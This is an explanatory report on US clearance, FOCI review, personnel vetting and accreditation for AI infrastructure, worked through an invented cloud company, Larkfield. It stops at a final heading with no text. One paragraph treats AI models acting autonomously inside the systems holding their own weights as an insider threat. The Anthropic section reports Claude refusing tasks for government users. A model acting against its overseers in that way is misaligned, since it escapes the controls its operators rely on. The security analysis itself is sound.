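# Security clearance and accreditation of facilities and personnel for sensitive AI infrastructure

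## What has to be approved, and by whom

In the United States, officials must approve four things before a private company may handle classified government information: the company's eligibility, the eligibility of the people who will do the work, the building's ability to protect the material, and the risk of running the computer system. The same four approvals apply to a shipyard and to an AI company that wants to run a language model on classified documents, and getting one does not guarantee getting another.

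In May 2026, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies will put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the department's grades for cloud systems. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 is for information up to the secret level, and Level 7 is for more tightly restricted data.

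Companies train and store most frontier models in commercial data centres where none of the four approvals applies. Those sites hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. US clearance law covers systems that process government secrets but mostly not these private sites, although both count as "sensitive AI infrastructure".

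### Classified information and who may see it

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines the three classification levels now in use by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: confidential for damage to national security, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when in real doubt between two.

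Besides meeting the harm requirement, the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction, and the person classifying it must have the formal authority to do so. The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced. This last condition is the main reason private AI models fall outside the system.

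Some material carries a restriction on top of its level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or comes from particular sources, methods or analytical processes. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets up the formal system that controls access to it. People sometimes mistakenly describe SCI as a fourth level above top secret. Someone with a top secret clearance still needs separate approval to see any SCI.

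A clearance alone does not entitle someone to see classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for contractors, defines an authorised person as someone with a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that they require the information to carry out a classified contract. Whoever holds the information decides whether that need exists, not the agency that granted the clearance. For example, a top secret clearance does not entitle an engineer who maintains one programme's servers to see another programme's files in the next rack.

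### The four approvals and the agencies that grant them

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP), established by executive order in January 1993, lets private companies hold classified information under common rules. Its implementing regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), provides for each of the four decisions.

| Approval | What it decides | Who grants it |
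|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Whether a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level | The NISP agency responsible for the company |
| Personnel clearance | Whether a person is eligible for access up to a given level | The same agency; SCI needs a further access approval from the intelligence side |
| Accreditation | Whether a physical space is fit for handling classified information | The same agency; for SCI, an intelligence agency's accrediting official |
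| Authorisation to operate | Whether the risk of running a particular computer system is acceptable | An authorising official whom the responsible agency designates |

Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to a company rather than a building. The regulations use the more accurate term "entity eligibility determination".

Five agencies run the programme: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Each is normally responsible for the classified information it gives to companies. The Pentagon also acts for every agency that has no role of its own in the programme and, by agreement, for most of Homeland Security. It delegates the daily work to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears most US contractors. ODNI acts for the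 CIA and controls sensitive compartmented information (SCI), whichever agency is responsible for the company. Each company is meant to answer to one agency, but a firm with both military and intelligence customers may answer to more than one.

The Information Security Oversight Office, a small office at the National Archives, supervises the programme and chairs a committee of officials and contractors. The office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a DCSA official telling the March meeting that the programme supports about 4,550 active classified computer systems. The contractors on the committee have divided their working groups along the same lines as the approvals, with one each for company vetting, clearances, physical security and system authorisation.

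Approval takes four decisions, on the people, the firm, the building and the software, because a check on one can miss problems in another. A well-vetted engineer can work for a firm that a foreign government controls, and a sound firm can hire a spy. Vetting the engineer and the firm doesn't show whether the building or the software is secure.

A facility clearance does not authorize a company to store classified material. That suits a consultancy whose cleared staff work only in government offices, but a cloud provider stores its customers' data, so it needs a second decision that it can safeguard the material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* allows three kinds of storage: approved security containers, vaults, and open storage areas that meet a federal construction standard. Rows of AI servers don't fit in security containers, so a data hall has to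 be a vault or an open storage area, and the agency must approve its alarm system before installation. Since January 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures. SCI has to be kept in a stricter kind of space, a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which has its own construction rules.

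An employee's access similarly depends on the company's eligibility. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, officials may vet employees while they are still examining the company, but no employee gets access until both decisions are favourable. The rules can also cover people whose jobs don't require classified information, because the operating manual in the Code of Federal Regulations defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of it. For example, a technician who replaces failed chips in a classified data hall may never need to read a document, but the rules still apply if reasonable physical measures cannot prevent the technician from seeing screens or overhearing conversations.

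The computer system is approved last. Even a company with its clearance, cleared staff and an approved room may not process classified files until an official has authorised the particular system. Authorisation means that the official accepts the system's risk, which is weaker than certifying that the system is secure. The official uses standards written by other bodies, including the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for federal systems that handle classified information. President Trump re-established the committee in June 2026 and made the director of the National Security Agency its head, as Hernandez reported in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (2026).

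### Private data centres and what attackers want from them

The weights of a frontier model would meet most of the criteria for classification in Obama's order. The order's categories include scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, and it isn't hard to describe the damage if a hostile state stole a model with strong hacking skills. But when a company trains a model with its own money on its own machines, the government neither owns nor controls the result, so no official can classify it under the order.

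A model that a company builds for the government could qualify for classification, since the order covers information that others produce for the government. Data on the design of nuclear weapons falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers "all data" on the subject and does not mention who owns it. An ordinary commercial training cluster meets neither description, so unless somebody does classified work there, its staff need no clearances and no security official has to approve the building.

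Other federal rules do apply to these sites. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, lists the main ones: government review of foreign investment and of property deals near military bases, a Justice Department programme that restricts foreign access to certain data, and export controls on advanced chips. These rules govern who owns a site, where its data goes and who may use its chips. None of them requires an official to determine that the engineers are trustworthy before the site opens. The guide advises operators to vet staff and contractors with privileged access, but this is a law firm's recommendation, not a legal requirement.

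The lack of a clearance regime matters more because these facilities hold valuable model weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy institute's report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, puts the cost of producing a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a thief could easily use them. At the time of the report, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on defending AI companies against the most capable states, said that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

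Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. Weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and moving them out unnoticed is difficult. But the trick that makes a training run work may be a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, and an employee can memorise those. Guards and network monitors do little to prevent this, so the main defence is choosing and supervising people.

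The third danger is sabotage, which can happen even when the victim is not ahead. Thiergart thinks the incentive grows as rivals draw level, because a delay of weeks at the wrong moment might decide who leads, but this forecast is untested. Physical attacks have already happened, according to WilmerHale, which cites drone strikes in March 2026 that hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, that damaged it.

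Several of the attack methods that most worry specialists start with someone near the equipment. An attacker can infer encryption keys by measuring a chip's electromagnetic signals or power use, or tamper with cables, cooling or power gear before it is installed. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against the first method, and that outsiders can hardly check because the designs are secret. Insiders have the simplest route. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

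Thiergart also wants companies to treat AI models themselves as a new type of insider threat, since a model may act with considerable autonomy inside the systems that hold its weights. The clearance rules don't cover this, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines an insider as a member of a contractor's cleared personnel. A model can't undergo a background investigation, so any check on it has to come through the approval of the computer system.

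### An invented case

Suppose that Larkfield, a cloud company, wants to run a commercial language model for a US intelligence agency. Larkfield is fictional, but its plan is plausible. In July, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos would run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for US intelligence and defence. Larkfield starts with no clearance, ordinary data centres, and a model that another firm developed. The agency's documents are top secret, and some are SCI. Larkfield needs the following, roughly in this order.

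1. **A sponsor.** Larkfield cannot apply for its own clearance. The agency has to sponsor it, or a contractor that already holds a clearance can do so. This can happen as early as the bidding stage, if bidders need to see classified information.
2. **A facility clearance at top secret.** Officials examine whether Larkfield exists under US law and is located in the United States, whether it has a record of honest dealing, and how far any foreign owner, lender or partner could influence it. Because of the SCI, they also have to decide whether it is eligible for that category.
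3. **Personnel clearances.** Larkfield's top manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme need theirs before the company's own clearance can come through, so this step overlaps with the one before. The engineers can go through vetting at the same time. Those who will work with SCI need the additional access approval.
4. **Accreditation of the data hall as a SCIF.** An ordinary vault will not do for SCI. Larkfield can build a hall to the intelligence community's standard or, like CoreWeave, move into accredited space.
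5. **An authorisation to operate.** An authorising official examines the servers, the cloud software and the model as one system and decides whether to accept the risk. Only then may anyone load the first classified document.

The model's developer needs no clearance if it hands over a copy of the weights and its staff never see a classified prompt or answer, because it then has no access to classified information. If Larkfield wants the developer's engineers in the hall to find out why the model fails on certain documents, the developer becomes a subcontractor with access. It then needs a sponsor, a facility clearance and cleared engineers, and Larkfield's clearance has to be at least as high as the developer's. Either way, the developer's original copy of the weights stays in its commercial data centre, and none of the five steps cover it.

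## Clearing the company and checking its foreign ownership

A facility clearance starts with a request from a sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared contractor. Under the current online text of eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the sponsor must show that the company needs classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, not just that it hopes to win such work.

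The usual evidence that a contractor needs classified access is DD Form 254, which lists the classified information the contractor will see, its level, and the protection it needs. The sponsor files the request in DCSA's online system, and DCSA staff check that the need is real. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Jones published in July 2026 by a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists the five main reasons for rejection that DCSA gave in a 2022 briefing. Two concern the need for access. Either the request shows no obvious reason for it, or the request relies on a call for bids that involves no classified access before the award. The other three are paperwork faults, such as a DD Form 254 that contradicts the request.

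DCSA also rejects companies that only need their staff vetted. A contract may require background checks for anyone who enters a base or administers an unclassified network, but that requirement doesn't qualify the company for a facility clearance. An AI company that sells the Pentagon a chatbot for unclassified work can't get one through that contract, however valuable its model weights are.

### The package and the decision

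Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it emails the company and starts counting days. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by a DCSA official responsible for company vetting, the company must upload its documents by day 20 and submit its managers' requests for investigation by day 45. Weekends and holidays count, according to Jones, and the managers' fingerprints are also due on day 45. DCSA has no published deadline for its own decision.

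For the day-20 package, the company signs DD Form 441, an agreement with the government to follow the security rules, and Standard Form 328 (SF-328), a declaration of foreign ties. It also uploads its governance documents, a chart of its owners, and a list of its key management personnel, meaning the people with power over the company or its classified work.

Two of the three managers who must be cleared have to be US citizens employed by the company: the facility security officer, who runs the security programme day to day, and the insider threat official. One person may hold more than one post. DCSA decides which other managers need a clearance, and the board can formally exclude the rest from classified information, using wording the regulation prescribes. The list of managers can include people a company does not expect. Jones points out that a silent investor with a veto on the board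 belongs on it.

DCSA staff check that the package is complete and start the managers' clearances, which involve the same kind of investigation as any other employee's. Analysts then look for weak points in the company's business and security, and for threats from foreign intelligence services. If they find a risk, DCSA negotiates terms with the company and may impose interim measures.

Most of the legal conditions are matters of record, such as where the company is incorporated. Others leave much to the judgement of officials, who must be satisfied that the company poses no unacceptable risk to national security and that any foreign influence over it is compatible with the national interest. A company can therefore be refused clearance even if its paperwork is faultless.

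DCSA can also grant less than a full clearance. An interim clearance lets a company start work while investigations continue, but DCSA grants it at its sole discretion. A limited clearance covers a single, narrowly defined contract or purpose, and the requesting agency must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk.

DCSA assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. A joint venture qualifies for a clearance only if it is a legal entity of its own, so two AI companies that sign a contract to work together without forming a new entity would each have to qualify.

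A full clearance lasts until DCSA ends it, either because the company no longer needs access to classified information or because it can't or won't protect that information. A milder sanction, invalidation, stops a company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. DCSA invalidated 24 clearances and revoked none in fiscal 2025, according to its budget documents, as cited by Jones.

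### How many companies get through

DCSA says it cannot give a typical processing time because too many things affect it, but it publishes volumes and rejection rates, which Jones has collected. In a memo that took effect in March 2023, DCSA reported rejection rates of 53% for sponsorship requests and 70% for the packages companies submit for a new or higher clearance.

According to DCSA's December 2025 newsletter, the agency receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Its fiscal 2027 budget request listed 1,132 clearances issued in fiscal 2025 and 247 cases pending. Earlier counts of pending cases were higher, at 307 and 482.

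Jones warns against reading the drop from 70% to 67% as an improvement, because the newer figure combines types of package that DCSA used to count separately. Even if the drop is real, 67% is far above the memo's target of 15%.

A company whose package is returned can correct and resubmit it. With 1,132 clearances a year on about 1,600 packages, most companies probably get through after a correction or two. In the 2023 figures, the average company package went through 2.5 rounds of review. The most common faults are sending a chart of the company's staff instead of its owners, giving vague answers about foreign contracts, and listing managers who don't match the company's own governance documents. According to *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures*, a guide to the 2023 changes, DCSA drops a resubmitted package from its queue if the same fault is still there.

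Companies put much of the blame on DCSA. The most detailed account of their complaints is the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The Pentagon office that oversees DCSA paid for the study. Between July and November 2025, MITRE held interviews and focus groups and sent out questionnaires, then sorted the answers into 74 challenges.

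MITRE's study had 105 participating organisations: 65 defence contractors and universities, 5 companies new to defence, 21 firms that sell security services, and 14 industry associations and councils. MITRE presents the results as the experience of 6,734 companies because it also counts the 6,629 that the service firms and associations represented.

The sample is still large enough to show which complaints recur, but it can't show how common they are among all cleared companies. It includes only five newcomers, which is very few for a study so focused on barriers to entry. MITRE also deliberately concentrated on industry's view. It interviewed a limited number of officials and did not ask for internal procedures, so the study includes little of DCSA's perspective.

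Officials told MITRE that over half of packages contain errors or gaps when first submitted. The companies did not dispute this, but they complained that DCSA points out the errors one at a time, so each corrected package comes back with a new objection.

They also said that regional offices gave different answers, and that some staff worked through a checklist without understanding the technology. One space company said DCSA told it to build two launchpads for the same rocket, one for commercial payloads and one for government payloads. Others praised individual DCSA staff but said they had to build good relations with them over time, which newcomers have not had the chance to do.

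After it is cleared, a company must still report changes in its ownership, management or sites, but once it files a report, DCSA's system blocks further ones until staff approve it. Companies said approval takes anywhere from days to more than a year, and some save up changes to avoid being locked out. Officials said the staff who handled the reports also made site visits, which took priority. These delays leave DCSA with outdated information about who controls a company, which the reports are supposed to prevent. The problem would be particularly bad for an AI startup that raises money every few months, because its ownership changes each time.

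### A contract to get cleared, and a clearance to get a contract

A company seeking its first clearance needs a sponsor, and the sponsor must justify the request with a classified contract. But agencies and large contractors prefer bidders that already hold a clearance, because those bidders can start at once.

The law doesn't require a company to win a contract before it is sponsored for a clearance, since sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage. Jones adds that a subcontractor may bid without a clearance if bidding involves nothing classified, and that a main contractor must ask for the clearance process to start if its prospective subcontractor isn't cleared.

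Companies of every size told MITRE that agencies rarely issue the DD-254 before they award the contract, so newcomers have nothing to base a sponsorship on. Six interviewees said contracting officials were unprepared to sponsor anyone or did not know how. One company wrote the form for its customer, but the two still needed four to six rounds over weeks or months.

Sponsorship by a large contractor tends to go more smoothly because the contractor knows the procedure. But smaller companies said that they accepted lower margins as subcontractors and that the sponsor could gain access to their intellectual property. Such access is a serious drawback for an AI startup whose main asset is an unpublished training method.

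A Pentagon programme partly addresses the problem by giving experts from uncleared companies temporary access for classified conversations. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. When MITRE described it, they liked the idea but thought it would be of little use, because the access only goes up to the secret level and most of the relevant work is top secret.

The need for a sponsor probably hinders large AI developers least. An agency that wants a particular frontier model has a strong reason to sponsor its developer, whereas a small firm with an unproven product has to persuade someone to sponsor it.

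### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Every company that seeks a facility clearance is also reviewed for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the legal test, which Kitzman quotes, a US company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, in a way that may expose classified information or harm classified contracts. The power counts even if it is indirect or has never been used, and it may come from shares, a contract or some other arrangement.

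Officials weigh factors including the record of espionage against US targets, the company's record on technology transfer, the sensitivity of the information, and whether a foreign government owns any part of the company. They also consider security agreements between the United States and the investor's country, so they would treat a British pension fund differently from a Chinese state bank with the same stake.

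If officials find that the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), it immediately becomes ineligible for a clearance. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the company and officials may then negotiate measures to reduce or remove the FOCI, but officials may not grant the clearance until those measures are in place.

The review begins with SF-328, which the government revised in May 2025. Companies use the form to disclose foreign shareholders, foreign citizens in senior positions, foreign power over board appointments, and foreign contracts, debts and income. They told MITRE that the new version takes between 3 and 300 hours to complete, with an average of 138. The time depends largely on how many questions a company answers "yes", since each "yes" requires further detail.

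Venture-funded companies find the form especially hard. DCSA may want to know who each fund's investors are, and the funds often don't want to disclose this. One interviewee had listed every owner down to one per cent and was still asked for more. Publicly listed companies know their largest shareholders from securities filings, but they can't easily rule out that many small foreign holdings are connected. In *Responses to FRN Comments*, its replies to public comments on the form, the government said that reasonable good-faith efforts to answer fully are enough.

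Industry and government disagree about how far down the ownership chain officials should ask. Many interviewees argued that a passive investor with no say over a fund's decisions can't influence the companies the fund invests in. The argument for asking anyway is that the legal test covers indirect and unused power, and officials can't judge whether an investor is passive if they don't know who it is. MITRE did not settle the question, and it found no comprehensive analysis based on DCSA's own data of whether the measures against FOCI are effective in proportion to their burden.

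### What the foreign owner gives up

The measures depend on how much power the foreign investor has. The operating manual for contractors, as published in the eCFR, provides for five main measures, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

| Instrument | Typical case | What it takes from the foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat | Very little: the board certifies that the investor will have no unauthorised access to classified information |
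| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not effectively control the company | Influence over security: it keeps its seat, but outside directors approved by the government join the board |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Control over classified work: it keeps a voice in the business, but the company may need further approval for the most sensitive information |
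| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Its votes, which pass to cleared US citizens approved by the government |
| Voting trust | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Legal title to its shares as well as its votes |

A majority owner therefore faces a trade-off between its role in running the company and the company's access to classified information. Under a special security agreement, the owner can still take part in running the company, but the company may need a further decision before it can access top secret information, SCI and a few other categories. A proxy agreement or voting trust removes that limit but makes the owner little more than a passive investor, although it can keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company.

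The instrument usually comes with several detailed plans. DCSA's slides for industry describe three: one for monitoring communications between the company and its foreign affiliates, one for keeping their premises apart, and one for keeping export-controlled information away from foreigners. Another plan covers any services the company shares with its parent, such as accounting or human resources, and typically takes six months to write, according to MITRE.

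One expert estimates that about 3% of the roughly 10,000 companies in the programme are under these arrangements. Those that spoke to MITRE wanted faster answers, but did not want the government to abandon the reviews. They reported needing DCSA's approval for joint marketing events and for a link to the parent company's website. One waited 19 months for DCSA to finalise mostly administrative changes to its proxy agreement. Another could not obtain its parent's commercial technology for over a year because the interim terms were stricter than the ones it had negotiated.

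MITRE puts the average time from submitting SF-328 to final approval at 40 weeks. Three interviewees reported about two years, and a newcomer with foreign owners may need up to three years for the whole facility clearance. MITRE gathered its evidence on FOCI from only 21 companies and individuals with experience of the subject. Eleven of them were companies already under mitigation, so the average probably reflects harder cases than those of firms with only American owners.

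### An AI company with a sovereign investor

An SF-328 contains confidential business information, so outsiders seldom learn how officials treated a particular company. The example here is therefore Larkfield, the invented cloud company from the previous section. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a foreign government, wants to invest in Larkfield.

If the fund buys 4% and gets no board seat, a board resolution would normally be enough. If it buys 15% and the right to appoint a director, Larkfield would need a security control agreement and at least one outside director. If it buys 60%, the choice is between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement, under which the fund would hand over its votes and could not run the company. Since Larkfield's customer has top secret documents and SCI, a special security agreement might not give Larkfield the access it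 needs, and a proxy agreement would be the safer way to get the contract.

The fund may have more influence through loans and contracts than through its shares. AI data centres are expensive to build, and the fund might lend Larkfield the money for its next site or become its largest customer. SF-328 covers debts and contracts for this reason. A 4% shareholder that could also call in a large loan has far more leverage than its votes alone give it, and officials would be entitled to ask for more than a board resolution.

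Larkfield could also put its classified work in a separate subsidiary to keep the parent's foreign investors away from that work. DCSA would assess the two companies separately and decide whether the parent needs a clearance or can be excluded from classified matters. This arrangement could protect the customer's documents, but not any model weights that stay with the parent, where the foreign investors would keep whatever influence they had.

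### Foreign ownership on unclassified contracts

FOCI reviews have so far mainly concerned classified work. Congress told the Pentagon to extend them to many other contracts in section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. The Pentagon's instruction, as Kitzman summarises it, covers existing and prospective contractors and subcontractors on contracts or research awards worth more than $5 million. DCSA would review their ownership and send its findings to the office awarding the contract, which could then ask a company to commit to reducing the risk.

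Purely commercial purchases are exempt by default, so an AI company that sells the Pentagon the same product it sells everyone else might avoid a review. But officials can order one if they see a risk to national security or sensitive data, and a model that handles military personnel records could easily pose such a risk.

When MITRE reported in December 2025, the Pentagon had not put the requirement into effect, and industry had been waiting five years for guidance. Nobody had explained how to calculate the $5 million threshold. A contract might start at $3 million and pass the threshold if the customer exercises its options, or a company might reach it through a series of small orders.

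Companies feared that the extra reviews would overwhelm DCSA and delay other companies' reviews. Those that already held facility clearances saw no point in a second review of the same owners. Companies also warned that some uncleared suppliers might stop selling to the Pentagon. These predictions come from companies that would bear the cost, but the concern about DCSA's capacity is reasonable given how long its current reviews take.

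### Excluding an American company: the Anthropic case

An American-owned company that does classified work can still lose the Pentagon's business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

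The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic says it had agreed to drop every other restriction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that Claude's presence in Pentagon systems was a significant risk and that no milder measure would be enough. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

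Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. One law defines a supply-chain risk as something an adversary might do, such as sabotage. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that a supplier enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements, and permanently blocked the designation made under that law.

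The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, and that the supplier's motive doesn't matter.

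The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused tasks for government users, and cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the model's use in a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that a critical defence system built on Claude might fail to act when needed. They rejected the claim that the designation was retaliation because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

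The factual basis was narrower than the Pentagon had first alleged. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals that the court cited. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates that changed it.

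Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. The Pentagon has a real interest in knowing in advance what a model will refuse to do. But developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to almost any developer that disagrees with the department over terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise concludes that the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

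Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. The company argued that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements to give notice and a chance to respond. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

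The designation stands for now, despite Anthropic's victory in California, and contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. If Larkfield had planned to run Claude for one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, it would have to find another model, even with its facility clearance in order.

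## Clearing the people

An employer has to nominate a person for a personnel clearance. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented cloud company, wants an engineer named Joan Petrie to maintain servers in its classified data hall. Petrie is a US citizen, as almost every cleared contractor must be. Officials can give a foreigner a limited authorisation in rare cases, but never for top secret information, so an AI company can't put its foreign engineers on top secret work. Petrie's vetting will bring up her husband's parents in India and the income she once failed to report from selling shares in a former employer.

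Larkfield's security officer confirms that the job needs access to top secret information and opens a case with DCSA. The agency carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). DCSA also makes 85% of national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

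### The questionnaire and the investigation

Petrie fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86). She lists where she has lived and worked in the past ten years, and answers questions about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. A knowingly false answer is a federal crime. Some private AI laboratories now model their vetting on this form.

The government has begun to replace it with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which merges three older forms and has simpler questions. Few applicants will get the new form for now. DCSA collected just over 300 between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of vetting reform. The council plans to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027.

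In the same quarter, investigators sent back 2.9% of cases for mistakes made at this stage, such as missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong level of investigation. Each case took an average of 12.5 days to correct.

A secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, which consists mostly of checks on criminal, credit and other records. A top secret clearance requires a Tier 5 investigation, which adds interviews with the applicant and with people who know her. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an essay by a former CIA executive, lists employers, neighbours, friends and family among the people investigators may question.

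The reform is also reducing the five tiers to three. Under the new scheme, secret clearances fall in the moderate tier, while top secret clearances and SCI fall in the high tier. The FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards in April 2026, and the others are due to follow by the end of September 2027.

### Adjudication and appeal

The investigator collects information about Petrie, but an adjudicator decides whether to clear her. The adjudicator applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the government-wide standard since 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

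Each guideline sets out what may count against an applicant and what may offset it. The adjudicator weighs the whole record and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Petrie's unreported income is a financial concern, but she has since corrected her tax return and paid what she owed, which counts in her favour. Her in-laws raise the question of foreign influence, so the adjudicator will want to know how close she is to them and whether they have ties to the Indian government or its intelligence services. Concealing either matter by leaving it off the form could have hurt her application more than the matter itself.

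Software already closes some secret-level cases that raise no issues or only minor ones, using rules that officials have approved. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is also testing AI on what one of its officials called "these little tiny decisions" in background checks, and sends the results to a human.

If the adjudicator is inclined to refuse Petrie, DCSA must first give her a statement of reasons, which can end a career. Lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is independent of DCSA, check the draft. In the year to March 2026 they reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90 (about 9%) as factually or legally wrong, the office's director said, according to Information Security Oversight Office minutes.

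Petrie can answer the statement in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she may call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. Either side can then appeal the judge's decision to a board. The courts offer little further recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since been reluctant to second-guess the merits of clearance decisions.

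### SCI access and the polygraph

Before Petrie can work with SCI, the customer has to nominate her for access, check her against stricter criteria that put particular weight on close relatives abroad, and brief her on the rules for the material. She then signs a second nondisclosure agreement.

This wait falls outside the published clearance times, which stop at the eligibility decision. At the March meeting of the programme's advisory committee, Jeffrey Spinnanger, the official who speaks for the Pentagon on industrial security, called it an administrative process rather than a security one (NISPPAC, 2026, transcript). The contract is already running during the wait, so the government may be paying for an engineer who has nothing to do. Spinnanger cited an industry estimate of about a million lost hours. One Air Force programme has cut the processing time by 60–80%.

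Whether someone seeking clearance must take a polygraph depends on the agency. The CIA requires its applicants to take one. Other agencies limit the test to questions about espionage, sabotage and leaks, or don't test everyone. A contractor can therefore have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) for years at one agency and face their first polygraph when they move to another.

### Q and L clearances

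The Energy Department has its own clearances because of Restricted Data, the nuclear information that falls under the Atomic Energy Act. The department's Q clearance requires the same tier of investigation as top secret, and its L clearance the same tier as secret.

The Energy Department's clearance levels do not match the Pentagon's exactly. An L clearance covers ordinary secret information but only confidential Restricted Data, so anyone who needs secret Restricted Data needs a Q clearance. If Larkfield installed a model on a weapons laboratory's classified computers, an engineer who could see the laboratory's design data would probably need a Q. A Pentagon clearance would help because the Energy Department can reuse the investigation behind it, but the department still makes its own decision.

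Most of the department's contractor cases are at the top secret level. Between October and December 2025, it reported 2,741 decisions on contractors at that level and 410 at the secret level, according to the oversight office's slides. The fastest 90% of new top secret-level cases took an average of 187 days in one month of 2025 and 153 days in another.

### How long contractors wait

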